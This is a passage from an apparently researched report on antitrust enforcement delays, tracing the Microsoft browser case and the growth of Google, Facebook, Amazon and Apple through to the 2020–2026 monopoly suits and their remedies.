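Ennis (2021) compared the timeline of *U.S. v. Microsoft* with the use of Internet Explorer. The settlement was approved in November 2002, 75 months after Netscape's complaint in August 1996 and 61 months after the government's first court filing in October 1997. No single source covers browser use for the whole period, so Ennis joined several sets of website visitor counts into one quarterly series from 1996 to 2012.

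Internet Explorer's share rose from under 20 percent to over 90 percent during those 75 months. It was about 45 percent in June 1998, when the appeals court overturned Jackson's early order, and roughly doubled in the next 53 months. The share fell gradually after the case and was below 50 percent by 2012.

Ennis then tested whether any event in the case matched a change in the trend. The test first converts the share, *s*, into ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). On this scale 20 percent is about −1.4, 50 percent is 0 and 90 percent is about 2.2. The conversion lets a straight line keep rising without passing 100 percent. Ennis fitted this model:

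*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *c*(*t* − *t*\*)*D*

Here *Y* is the converted share, *t* is time and *t*\* is the date of a possible break. *D* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, so *c* measures how much the slope changes at the break.

Ennis tried five dates: the first filing, the main suit, the breakup order, its reversal, and the end of the court's review of the settlement. The last fitted best, and its *c* was negative, meaning the trend turned downward. Ennis also tested every quarter in the series, and the best fit was the last quarter of 2002, when Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement. The quarters on either side fitted almost as well.

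Ennis suggests that this could reflect the long-run success of antitrust enforcement, but also says that the test was not designed to find causes. This caution is necessary because a model that allows only one bend will tend to put it near the peak of any series that rises and then falls, whatever caused the fall. Internet Explorer's share was over 90 percent by late 2002, so it could not rise much further. Firefox and then Google's Chrome later took its users, and the settlement may or may not have helped those browsers.

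Internet Explorer's rise doesn't prove harm either. Netscape charged business customers for its browser while Microsoft gave its own away, and even Jackson found that Microsoft had improved browsers and made them cheaper. Some people would have switched to Internet Explorer without pressure from Microsoft.

The timing still shows the harm a delay can do. A market tips when one product gets so far ahead that most of the remaining users move to it and its rivals cannot recover. The browser market tipped while the courts were deciding the case. The internet company America Online bought Netscape in 1999, the year of Jackson's findings, and kept Internet Explorer as its own default browser. The terms that took effect in 2002 could protect future competitors, but they came too late for Netscape. If the appeals court had upheld Jackson's early order, Internet Explorer would probably have grown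 more slowly. But such an order can also forbid conduct that a court later finds legal, which Ennis counts as a drawback of acting early.

### Did the case make room for Google?

People reached Google's search engine through a browser, and by 2002 about nine in ten of them used Microsoft's. In principle, Microsoft could have steered them to a search engine of its own. Some people believe it held back because of the antitrust case against it, much as Wu believes IBM held back because of its own case. Gates did say that antitrust affected everything Microsoft did afterwards.

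Langlois thinks Microsoft would have missed its chance anyway. It put Internet Explorer under the managers of its older products, who wanted the browser to support Windows, not replace it. This left an opening for a company that was happy for people to do everything on the web. Langlois also argues that a company afraid of antitrust would not have bought Nokia's phone business. But Microsoft bought it in 2014, after the oversight had ended, so the purchase is weak evidence about the years when Google was small.

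Microsoft's conduct during the trial is better evidence for Langlois. It added a media player to Windows in 1999, which a frightened company would be unlikely to have done. Ennis also found no change in the browser trend when Jackson issued his findings or ordered the breakup. If the case restrained Microsoft, it probably did so after the appeals court confirmed in 2001 that the company had broken the law. The settlement stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers who installed competing software, which may have helped new browsers, but none of its main terms dealt with search engines. The case could plausibly have helped Google, but nobody has tied a particular Microsoft decision about search to the case the way Watson's memoirs do for IBM's software.

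### The five dates

IBM's share of computer installations had passed two thirds by 1955. Complaints in the 1960s came mainly from competitors, which is not enough to count as public alarm. The table therefore dates public alarm about IBM to 1969, when the government's suit made the dispute a national one. Microsoft's share of desktop operating systems had passed two thirds by 1990, and perhaps some years earlier, which would lengthen its notice delay. Public alarm about Microsoft dates from 1997, when the Senate held hearings on the company.

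| | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Firm passes two thirds of its market | By 1955 | By 1990 |
| First official inquiry opens | Before 1968 | 1990 |
| Public alarm becomes widespread | 1969 | 1997 |
| Justice Department files the decisive suit | 1969 | 1998 |
| Remedy takes effect | None (suit dropped in 1982) | 2002 |
| Notice delay | At least 14 years | At least 7 years |
| Action delay | None | 1 year |
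| Court delay | 13 years, without a remedy | 4 years |
| Response time | No remedy | At least 12 years |

If alarm about Microsoft began with the first complaint in 1994, the notice delay and the action delay are each 4 years. The table's short action delay also leaves out the 1995 decree, which took officials five years of work before the decisive suit.

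## Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple grow with little opposition, 1998–2019

When a judge approved Microsoft's settlement in 2002, Google was four years old, Amazon sold mostly books, music and films, Apple had a few percent of the personal computer market, and Facebook did not exist. By September 2020 investors valued the four companies at more than $5 trillion, over a third of the value of the S&P 100 index, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). Most of the steps the companies took in between were product launches, contracts and purchases of small firms, and American officials challenged very few of them.

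### Google pays to be the default

Google grew at first because its search results were better than older search engines' results. It sells advertising next to the results and pays other companies to make it their default, the search engine a browser or phone uses unless someone changes the setting. Apple made Google the default in its Safari browser in 2003 and later received a share of the advertising revenue.

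Suppose the users of a browser make 1,000 searches a day. Google earns 5 cents from each search, and a smaller rival earns 3 cents because fewer advertisers bid for its ad space. If Google is the default, it earns $50 from all 1,000 searches and pays half of that, $25, to the browser maker. If the rival is the default, some users switch back to Google, so the rival handles only 700 searches and earns $21. Even if the rival paid the browser maker all $21, it couldn't match Google's $25. Google would have earned $15 from the other 300 searches without paying anyone, so it pays $25 to earn an extra $35. The rival needs more searches to attract advertisers, but it can't afford to become the default and get those searches.

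Search engines also improve by recording which results people click, and being the default search engine brings in more of these records. In 2005 Google bought Android, an operating system for phones. Google let phone makers use Android for free, but its contracts required them to install Google's apps and make them the defaults. This helped Google extend its lead in search from computers to phones.

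Google built its advertising business partly by buying other companies. DoubleClick, its most important purchase, made software that many websites used to choose which ads to show. Google already had a very large number of advertisers, and the purchase gave it control of a leading tool for selling advertising space. It then ran an exchange where buyers and sellers of that space met.

In 2008 Google dropped a plan to sell ads for Yahoo, its largest rival, after the Justice Department threatened to sue. The department put Google's share of US search advertising above 70 percent that year. A federal judge later found that Google handled about 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and almost 90 percent in 2020. The measurement firm comScore, which counted differently, put Google's share of searches at about two thirds as late as 2012.

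### Facebook buys two fast-growing apps

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004. A social network becomes more useful to each person as more of their friends join, so a newcomer has to offer something the leader does badly. Instagram made it easy to share photos from a phone, and WhatsApp let people send messages abroad without paying for texts. Either app could have gathered enough users to become a general social network.

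Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. The House Judiciary Committee obtained internal messages from around the time of each deal. In April 2012 Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups" and agreed with an engineer that Instagram was a threat. The day before Facebook announced the WhatsApp deal, a senior executive proposed spending 5 to 10 percent of the company's market value every couple of years to "shore up" its position.

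By 2018 Facebook's managers were discussing how to stop Facebook and Instagram from taking users from each other. A former Instagram employee told the committee that Zuckerberg had in effect ordered Instagram not to compete. These messages are good evidence of why Facebook bought the apps, but not of how large Instagram would have become on its own, since it had 13 employees and no revenue at the time of the purchase.

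### Amazon and Apple own the markets they sell in

Amazon opened its site to other merchants in 1999 and began listing their goods alongside its own in 2000. Their goods attracted shoppers, who in turn attracted more merchants. By 2018 other merchants accounted for 58 percent of the value of physical goods sold on Amazon, up from 3 percent in 1999.

A seller who makes $10 on each kettle before fees might sell 80 a month through Amazon and 20 through its own website. If Amazon charges a fee of $5 a kettle, the seller earns $600 a month. If Amazon raises the fee to $8, the seller earns $360. Leaving Amazon would reduce that to $300 if only 10 of the 80 customers followed, so the seller stays. Until March 2019, Amazon's US contracts banned sellers from charging less elsewhere, so the seller could not use lower prices to draw customers to its own website. Amazon also competes with these sellers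 by selling its own goods, and it can see what they sell. A survey cited by the House Judiciary Committee estimated that 850,000 sellers, about 37 percent of those active worldwide, had no income besides their Amazon sales.

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a year after the first iPhone. Throughout the 2010s, ordinary users could not install iPhone apps from anywhere else, and Apple generally kept 30 percent of the price of apps and of digital goods sold inside them. From 2011 it barred apps from linking to websites that sold these digital goods for less. A music service that charged $10 a month through its app therefore received $7. In 2015 Apple launched its own music service, which paid no commission. Its rival Spotify charged iPhone users an extra $3 a month for a time, and complained to the European Commission in 2019.

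Apple had sold only about six million iPhones when it set its 30 percent commission, and developers could easily ignore the iPhone. The rate hardly changed, but it became a problem for developers as iPhone sales grew. Apple says the commission pays for the store and its security checks, and other software stores charged similar rates.

| Company | Market that critics usually name | US share | Passed two thirds? |
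|---|---|---|---|
| Google | General search | About 80% in 2009, almost 90% in 2020 | Yes, between 2008 and 2012 |
| Facebook | Social networks for friends and family | Over 60% from 2011, by the FTC's later allegation | Disputed |
| Amazon | Online retail | 40% to over 50% in 2020 | No |
| Apple | Smartphones | About half in 2019 | No |

Only Google clearly crossed the market-share threshold used to date dominance in the earlier cases. Amazon's share also counts only online sales, which made up about 11 percent of American retail spending in 2019, so Amazon had perhaps 5 percent of all retail sales. Critics of Apple and Amazon mostly focus on each company's power over the businesses that depend on it, and market share is a poor measure of that power.

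### Why American officials let the steps pass

American courts and agencies applied the consumer-welfare standard, under which conduct breaks antitrust law only if it leaves consumers worse off, usually through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. The name is slightly misleading, because Robert Bork, the law professor who popularized it in 1978, also counted gains to producers. In the early twentieth century, officials had asked how a large firm treated its competitors. According to Lamoreaux, courts and agencies set that question aside under the new approach just before a new group of large firms made it relevant again.

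The standard is hard to apply to a free service such as a search engine, because users pay no price that could rise. The harm might instead be more advertising, weaker privacy, or higher ad prices that advertisers pass on in the price of other goods. All of these are harder to prove than a price increase, and a regulator also has to weigh them against a free product that people like.

Officials expected new companies to weaken the dominant ones. News Corporation bought MySpace, once the leading social network, for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. New technology had also weakened IBM, and later Microsoft. In 1984 the law professor Frank Easterbrook used similar reasoning to argue for caution in antitrust cases. He wrote that a monopoly that courts wrongly leave alone will attract competitors, but a ruling that wrongly condemns a useful practice stops everyone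 from using it and may stand for decades. This argument is much weaker where a dominant firm can buy the competitors it attracts.

Merger review had its own limits, because officials judged each purchase by itself. The House Judiciary Committee found that the FTC had extensively investigated only one of Facebook's nearly 100 acquisitions, Instagram.

### Three acquisitions that regulators cleared

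| Acquisition | Price | Announced | FTC decision | European decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleClick, by Google | $3.1 billion | April 2007 | Cleared, December 2007 | Cleared, March 2008 |
| Instagram, by Facebook | $1 billion | April 2012 | Closed without action, August 2012 | Cleared by Britain, August 2012 |
| WhatsApp, by Facebook | $19 billion | February 2014 | Cleared, April 2014 | Cleared, October 2014 |

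The FTC approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that the two companies did not compete directly, since Google was still developing its own version of DoubleClick's product and other firms already sold similar products. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented, partly because the deal would combine two large collections of data about people's online behaviour.

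British officials treated Instagram mainly as a photo app with several competitors. That was accurate in 2012, but it did not show whether Instagram could grow into a competitor to Facebook.

When Facebook moved to buy WhatsApp, the FTC sent both companies a letter telling them to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would link them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information but left the merger in place.

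### The Google inquiry that closed in 2013

The FTC spent 19 months investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results. Its staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents. Most of the complaints came from specialised search sites, such as those that compare shop prices. Google showed its own shopping results prominently and moved all but one or two competing comparison sites off the first page.

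In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), the commissioners accepted that the sites Google had demoted had lost a lot of traffic, but found that Google had mainly been trying to improve its results. Google had tested its changes on users and moved its own content down when users disliked it, and other search engines had adopted similar designs. The commissioners did not want to second-guess product design, warned that "condemning legitimate product improvements risks harming consumers", and unanimously closed this part of the inquiry. Google promised to stop copying content from certain competing websites and to drop some restrictions on advertisers who also used other search engines.

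Leaked staff papers later started a dispute about whether the commissioners had ignored their experts. They had not done so on search results. After the first leak, the FTC (2015) said its lawyers' and economists' bureaus had both recommended the outcome the commissioners chose. But its lawyers had advised suing over the contracts that made Google the exclusive search engine on many phones. *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), a page by the privacy campaign group EPIC, says the commissioners refused because phones were a small part of the search market. The FTC's economists put phones' share at 8 percent, according to the blogger Dan Luu. By 2021 phones and tablets accounted for about 62 percent of Google searches.

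Manne and Auer (2021) defend the decision in *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation*. They point out that the lawyers made mistakes too. The lawyers wrote in their memo that 92 percent of visitors to Yelp, a review site, came from Google, but that figure left out Yelp's own phone app, which produced about 40 percent of its searches. Manne and Auer also argue that payments for default status help make phones cheaper, and that uncertainty about the future is a reason not to intervene. Ken Heyer, an FTC economist, doubted that any remedy for Google's treatment of specialised sites would be both effective and proportionate.

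Heyer's objection is weaker for the phone contracts. A court could have banned exclusivity without telling Google how to rank results, and in 2013 most of the growth in phone searches was still to come. If the lawyers had been wrong, Google would have lost some exclusive deals but kept a popular product. The Justice Department sued over similar contracts in 2020.

### The same conduct in Europe

Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission about Google in 2009, and the Commission opened a formal case in November 2010. The Commission spent years negotiating with Google over three settlement offers before bringing charges in 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service and demoting competitors. European judges upheld the decision in 2021 and, on final appeal, in September 2024.

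The Commission had looked at much the same conduct as the FTC. The FTC mainly considered whether the new design was better for users, while the Commission gave more weight to Google's unequal treatment of competing services. This fits the special responsibility that European law places on a dominant firm.

From September 2017, Google let competing comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. Rivals and consumer groups said this did little to restore competition. Manne and Auer take the poor results as support for the FTC's restraint. The delay could also explain them, since the order came almost seven years after the case opened and Foundem had already closed in 2016.

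### Acquisitions too small to report

The FTC also examined 616 deals between 2010 and 2019 that the five largest technology companies, including Microsoft, did not have to report. This count left out patent purchases and deals made only to hire staff. About 65 percent of the deals cost between $1 million and $25 million. More than half of the acquired companies for which the FTC had figures employed between one and ten people outside sales. Only 94 deals exceeded the usual size threshold for reporting, and deals above it can be exempt for other reasons. Counting debts that the buyer took over would have put three more deals above the threshold, and counting deferred pay to founders and key staff would have added nine, so better valuation rules alone would have caught few of the deals.

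Tech Newsday's *FTC Presents Findings From Small Tech Merger Study* (2021) reports that Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter called the purchases a "Pac-Man strategy" because hundreds of them might together produce a monopoly, even if each looked harmless. The count does not show how many of the 616 companies were potential competitors, and some were probably bought just to obtain a useful piece of software quickly.

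Better evidence on unreported mergers comes from other industries. In 2001 Congress raised the main reporting threshold from as little as $10 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares newly exempt deals with deals still large enough to report and, within each group, mergers between competitors with other mergers. Mergers between competitors rose sharply only among the newly exempt deals, whereas a general boom should have raised all types of merger in both groups. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers between competitors fell almost to zero. Companies seem to have attempted mergers that they would previously have expected the government to block.

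In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objects that the study's industry categories are so broad that many of these "competitors" may not have competed at all. He adds that the figures cannot be used to distinguish harmful mergers from useful ones, a limit Wollmann had acknowledged.

Kidney dialysis clinics provide some of the missing evidence. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann) covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC required a sale in almost 90 percent of cases. It hardly ever did so for unreported purchases, even those that created a local monopoly. After unreported purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent,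 and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent. The government sets most dialysis prices, so a study of prices alone would have missed this harm, and might also miss harm from a free online service.

A dominant company can also buy a small one to shut it down. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tested for this in the drug industry, where they could follow a project after its owner changed. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects. Acquired projects that overlapped were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development than those that did not.

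The result held for companies that had only one project, so it does not depend on buyers dropping the weakest of several. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers mainly wanted the scientists. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the reporting threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data were made to stop a competing drug. They do not conclude that society lost overall, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects.

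Instagram and WhatsApp do not fit this pattern, because Facebook kept both running and they grew enormously. If users lost anything, it was competition between the apps and Facebook.

### Opinion turns, 2017–2020

In January 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student, published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" in the *Yale Law Journal*. She argued that under the consumer-welfare standard, antitrust law no longer served its original purpose and understated the danger of predatory pricing. McGee had concluded from the Standard Oil record that selling below cost was usually too expensive to be worthwhile. Khan replied that investors had rewarded Amazon for pursuing growth over profit, so it could afford losses that would once have made predatory pricing irrational. She suggested either restoring older limits on such conduct or regulating dominant platforms as public utilities.

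Criticism of the companies soon came from both left and right. *Hunting the Big Five* (Langlois 2018), a hostile reply to Khan, notes that even *The Economist*, which usually defends free markets, called for a rethink of antitrust in 2017. In 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That scandal was about privacy, but it made many people more willing to believe the company had too much power.

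The House Judiciary Committee opened its investigation in June 2019. The Justice Department announced a review of large online platforms in July, and about fifty attorneys general began investigating Google in September. After sixteen months and almost 1.3 million documents, the House committee's Democratic majority published a 449-page report in October 2020. It concluded that all four companies abused their control over other businesses' access to customers. Khan had worked on the investigation as a lawyer, so her article and the report are not fully independent evidence that opinion had changed. But ProMarket (2020) describes a review of 21 reports by 17 competition authorities and expert panels. Most of these bodies also wanted governments to do more, though they disagreed about how.

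Public alarm about Google therefore dates from 2017, a notice delay of 5 to 9 years. A Senate subcommittee had questioned Google's chairman in 2011, but the complaints then came largely from competitors, and the pressure faded after the FTC closed its inquiry. If alarm began with that hearing, the delay is between minus 1 and 3 years.

### Was any harmful power missed?

Some economists and lawyers think the officials who waited were right. Langlois asks how consumers can be worse off with free information and cheap, fast delivery of almost anything. ITIF, a technology policy institute, argues in *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) that the House committee ignored how new products displace market leaders and treated long-term investment as predatory. Manne and Auer point to the growth of Pinterest, Airbnb and TikTok, and to a large fall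 in the cost of online advertising.

The committee, in contrast, heard from businesses that had to pay Google steadily more for ads. Both could be true if each ad became cheaper but businesses needed more of them to reach the same customers. Kerosene prices also fell under Standard Oil, so low prices are weak evidence of healthy competition. And most of the successful newcomers offered something other than general search, in which no competitor came close to Google.

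Nobody has measured the overall harm from these four companies as well as Wollmann did for dialysis. He could compare thousands of acquisitions in separate local markets, but Facebook bought Instagram two years after its launch, and there was no second Instagram to compare it with.

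## The suits against the technology companies and their results, 2020–2026

Between October 2020 and March 2024, federal agencies filed five monopoly suits against the four companies, two of them against Google. By December 6, 2026, Google had lost both its cases, Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) had won its own, and Amazon and Apple had not gone to trial. No judge in these cases had made a company sell a business.

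### The search contracts

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. The FTC had decided in 2013 not to sue over similar contracts. After a trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results.

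According to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Mehta put Google's share of general search at 89 percent, and at almost 95 percent on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent. The department wrote the brief to defend its victory, but it quotes Mehta at length. He objected to how Google had protected its lead, not to its having built a better search engine.

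Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, and Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. Makers of Android phones had to install Google's Chrome browser and put a Google search box on the home screen to license its app store. Other contracts gave them a share of the advertising revenue if they installed no rival search engine. Users could switch to Bing, but few did. About half of all American searches went through the defaults covered by these contracts.

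Mehta found that the contracts kept rivals too small to collect the click data they needed to improve. The contracts also discouraged newcomers. Investors treated search as a "no fly zone", and Apple could have built its own search engine but stood to lose billions of dollars a year by doing so. Google was able to raise the price of text ads, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time.

Google says it won the contracts by having the best product. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), the company points out that Apple and Mozilla testified that they feature Google because of its quality. But Mehta found that Google's partners renewed their contracts without seriously considering anyone else, largely because the contracts had kept rivals weak.

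Google also made itself harder to investigate. The Justice Department says the company destroyed internal messages for several years while it was legally required to keep them, and trained employees not to create "bad" evidence that regulators could use.

### Generative AI and the search remedy

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, hardly came up at the 2023 trial. By the time Mehta held a three-week hearing on remedies in 2025, people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. An Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing rivals did. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

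The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and to stop paying for default status. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. He reasoned that a more drastic remedy requires stronger proof that illegal conduct caused the monopoly. The contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance but were not its only cause, so he would not order a sale of Chrome.

Instead he banned exclusive contracts for six years. A company that makes Google its default must be free to choose again every year and, for example, to use a different search engine in private browsing. Google must also give qualified competitors a single copy of some of its search index and data on how people use its results. For five years it must supply them with search results and text ads to show on their own sites. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its searches. The limit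 then falls each year, so competitors have to build their own systems.

The arrival of AI made these orders broader. Google could have used the same kind of contract to make Gemini the default assistant on phones, so the ban covers Gemini too. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also get the data and the search results. Google objects to this on appeal because chatbots played no part in the original violation.

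But AI also made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. He thought AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than older search engines had been. He also feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them and might make phones and browsers worse or more expensive. He said he was prepared to reconsider if his other orders did not restore competition, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, notes that nobody knows when he might do so.

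The earlier example of a browser shows why the payments matter. Google paid $25 a day to be the default, while the rival would have earned 3 cents on each of 700 searches and could offer at most $21. If Google's text ads now help the rival earn 4 cents a search, it can offer up to $28. But Google would lose those 700 searches, worth $35 at 5 cents each, if it lost the default, so it can still outbid the rival until the rival earns as much per search as Google does. If Google could not pay at all, the browser maker would probably take the rival's $28, and most of the browser's users would get a search engine they might like less.

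Mehta cited a study that predicted a similar outcome. It estimated that a payment ban would significantly reduce Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, since most currently prefer Google. The Justice Department replies that the study did not measure the long-run benefit of restoring competition.

The department also argues that Mehta considered such harm too early. In a 1961 case about the chemical company du Pont's illegal purchase of another company's stock, the Supreme Court told judges to first find a remedy that restores competition. They may weigh the harm to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. Mehta never decided whether his orders would work without a payment ban, and he conceded that continued payments could "blunt the effectiveness" of the other remedies. The states say in their own filing that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults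 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

### Which search remedies are in force

Mehta entered his final judgment on December 5, 2025. Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and the Justice Department and the states did the same on February 3. The government is contesting the decision on payments but has accepted the one on Chrome. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026.

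PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* dates the start of the remedies to 180 days after the judgment, or early June 2026. On that schedule, the ban on exclusive contracts is in force. Data sharing takes longer, because a technical committee has to help settle privacy and security standards before competitors receive any data.

Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing orders during its appeal, and he refused in May. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him as saying that sharing was still months away and that nobody could yet judge the harm it might do, so Google can ask again. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since complained that the government is demanding more than the order requires. Google's competitors may still be waiting for the data more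 than two years after it lost the case.

### Advertising technology

The second Google case concerned the software used to sell ads on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to manage its advertising space and an exchange to auction that space to advertisers. Google owns a leading product of each kind. It got its ad server, now called DFP, by buying DoubleClick, a purchase the FTC cleared in 2007. Its exchange, AdX, charges publishers a 20 percent fee.

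The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google on January 24, 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema held a trial in September 2024. On April 17, 2025, she ruled that Google had illegally gained and kept monopolies in both kinds of software and illegally tied the two products together.

Suppose a newspaper earns $1,000 a day from ads with AdX and $700 without it, and a rival ad server would save it $100 a day compared with DFP. The newspaper would switch if it could keep using AdX. But Google required publishers to use DFP to get proper access to AdX, so the newspaper would lose $300 a day in ad revenue to save $100. The tie could therefore keep publishers on DFP even when a rival offered a better ad server.

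Brinkema also looked at Google's whole strategy and its effect on competition instead of assessing each act in isolation, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's analysis of the ruling, *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*. Her approach suits gradual accumulation better than separate merger reviews do, but Google had owned DoubleClick for about 17 years by the time she could apply it.

The government asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and, eventually, give up control of DFP. She refused in a two-page order on September 2, 2026, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. According to Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026), she gave the parties 30 days to propose a final judgment.

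Montoya (2026) criticises the opinion in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* and sets out Brinkema's reasons. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and that rules on Google's conduct could do the same job. She agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture as a remedy for tying. She criticised the government for not having secured a buyer. She also thought AI might threaten the growth of display advertising, though she accepted that it had affected this market less than search.

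The time a sale would take also counted against it. "Time is of the essence," Brinkema said at closing arguments in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Judge Signals Concerns Over DOJ-Backed Ad Exchange Sale* (2025). An order to sell AdX would almost certainly have been on hold during Google's appeal, perhaps for years, while rules on conduct could start to work within a year. Digiday reports that she was also concerned during the trial that nobody could confidently predict the market three to five years ahead, and that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review.

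Under Brinkema's rules, DFP must work with other exchanges the same way it works with AdX, and Google's most popular tool for buying ads must not favour Google's own exchange. The rules last six years, though the government wanted fifteen, and they do not cover the tool that Google sells to large advertisers.

Critics think that Google will find ways around the remedies. Montoya notes that the company had repeatedly invented new tactics when it gave up old ones, and that there was evidence it had violated orders from regulators abroad. The Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). Vaheesan writes that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy (*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026). Vaheesan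 works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side.

Google argues that its system handles 55 million requests a second and that a breakup could disrupt websites that depend on it for income. That risk is real, but supervision is also a problem, because a monitor now has to spot unfair treatment in a huge number of very fast auctions. Like Bell before its breakup, Google has an incentive to hold back competitors as long as it owns both products. A sale would have taken longer but would have removed that incentive.

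The ruling may not be final. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a sale. Google is pursuing its own appeal and wants to pause a trial in New York, where publishers are suing it over the same business. The publishers are trying to keep that trial on schedule, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

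### Meta and the need to prove present power

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency had allowed at the time. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not supported its claim that Facebook was a monopoly. The agency filed a more detailed version two months later, but the trial did not begin until April 2025. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then renamed Meta.

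The FTC argued that Meta had monopolized "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. This definition excluded TikTok, where people mostly watch videos by strangers. But MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that friends now produce less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent of those in Instagram's. Meta decides what its feeds show, so these figures partly reflect its own choices, but they also suggest that it was copying what made TikTok popular, as a company with a serious competitor would. Judge Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps.

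The choice of market decided the case. If people spend 80 minutes on Meta's apps for every 20 minutes they spend on other apps for keeping up with friends and family, Meta has 80 percent of that market. If the same people also spend 100 minutes on TikTok and YouTube, Meta has 40 percent of the wider market, a smaller share than any American court is known to have treated as monopoly power.

The FTC had to prove that Meta still had monopoly power, not just that it had been a monopolist in, say, 2015. The agency had sued under a law that allows an order only against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. This requirement is reasonable, because a breakup can do little to restore competition if strong competitors have already arrived. But it also lets a company keep what it gained from a monopoly if the monopoly ends before the trial does. If the FTC had sued in 2014, it would not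 have had to argue about TikTok, which did not yet exist.

Most of the states had filed a parallel suit in 2020, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because they had waited too long to challenge publicly known purchases. Federal agencies generally do not face that defence, so the FTC's case continued.

The FTC has appealed, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the suit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Meta. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the Chamber and others dispute the FTC's account of both social media competition and the law that allows the agency to sue.

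### Amazon and Apple

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that it punishes sellers who charge less on other websites and in effect forces sellers to pay for its delivery service. The trial in Seattle is set for March 29, 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). That date may change because a California judge has called the planned January start of the state's separate case against Amazon unrealistic. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether the other trials must move too.

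The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that it restricts apps and devices that would make it easier to leave the iPhone. That case has also not yet gone to trial. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no wins and three losses in the two agencies' attempts to break up large technology companies.

### The five dates

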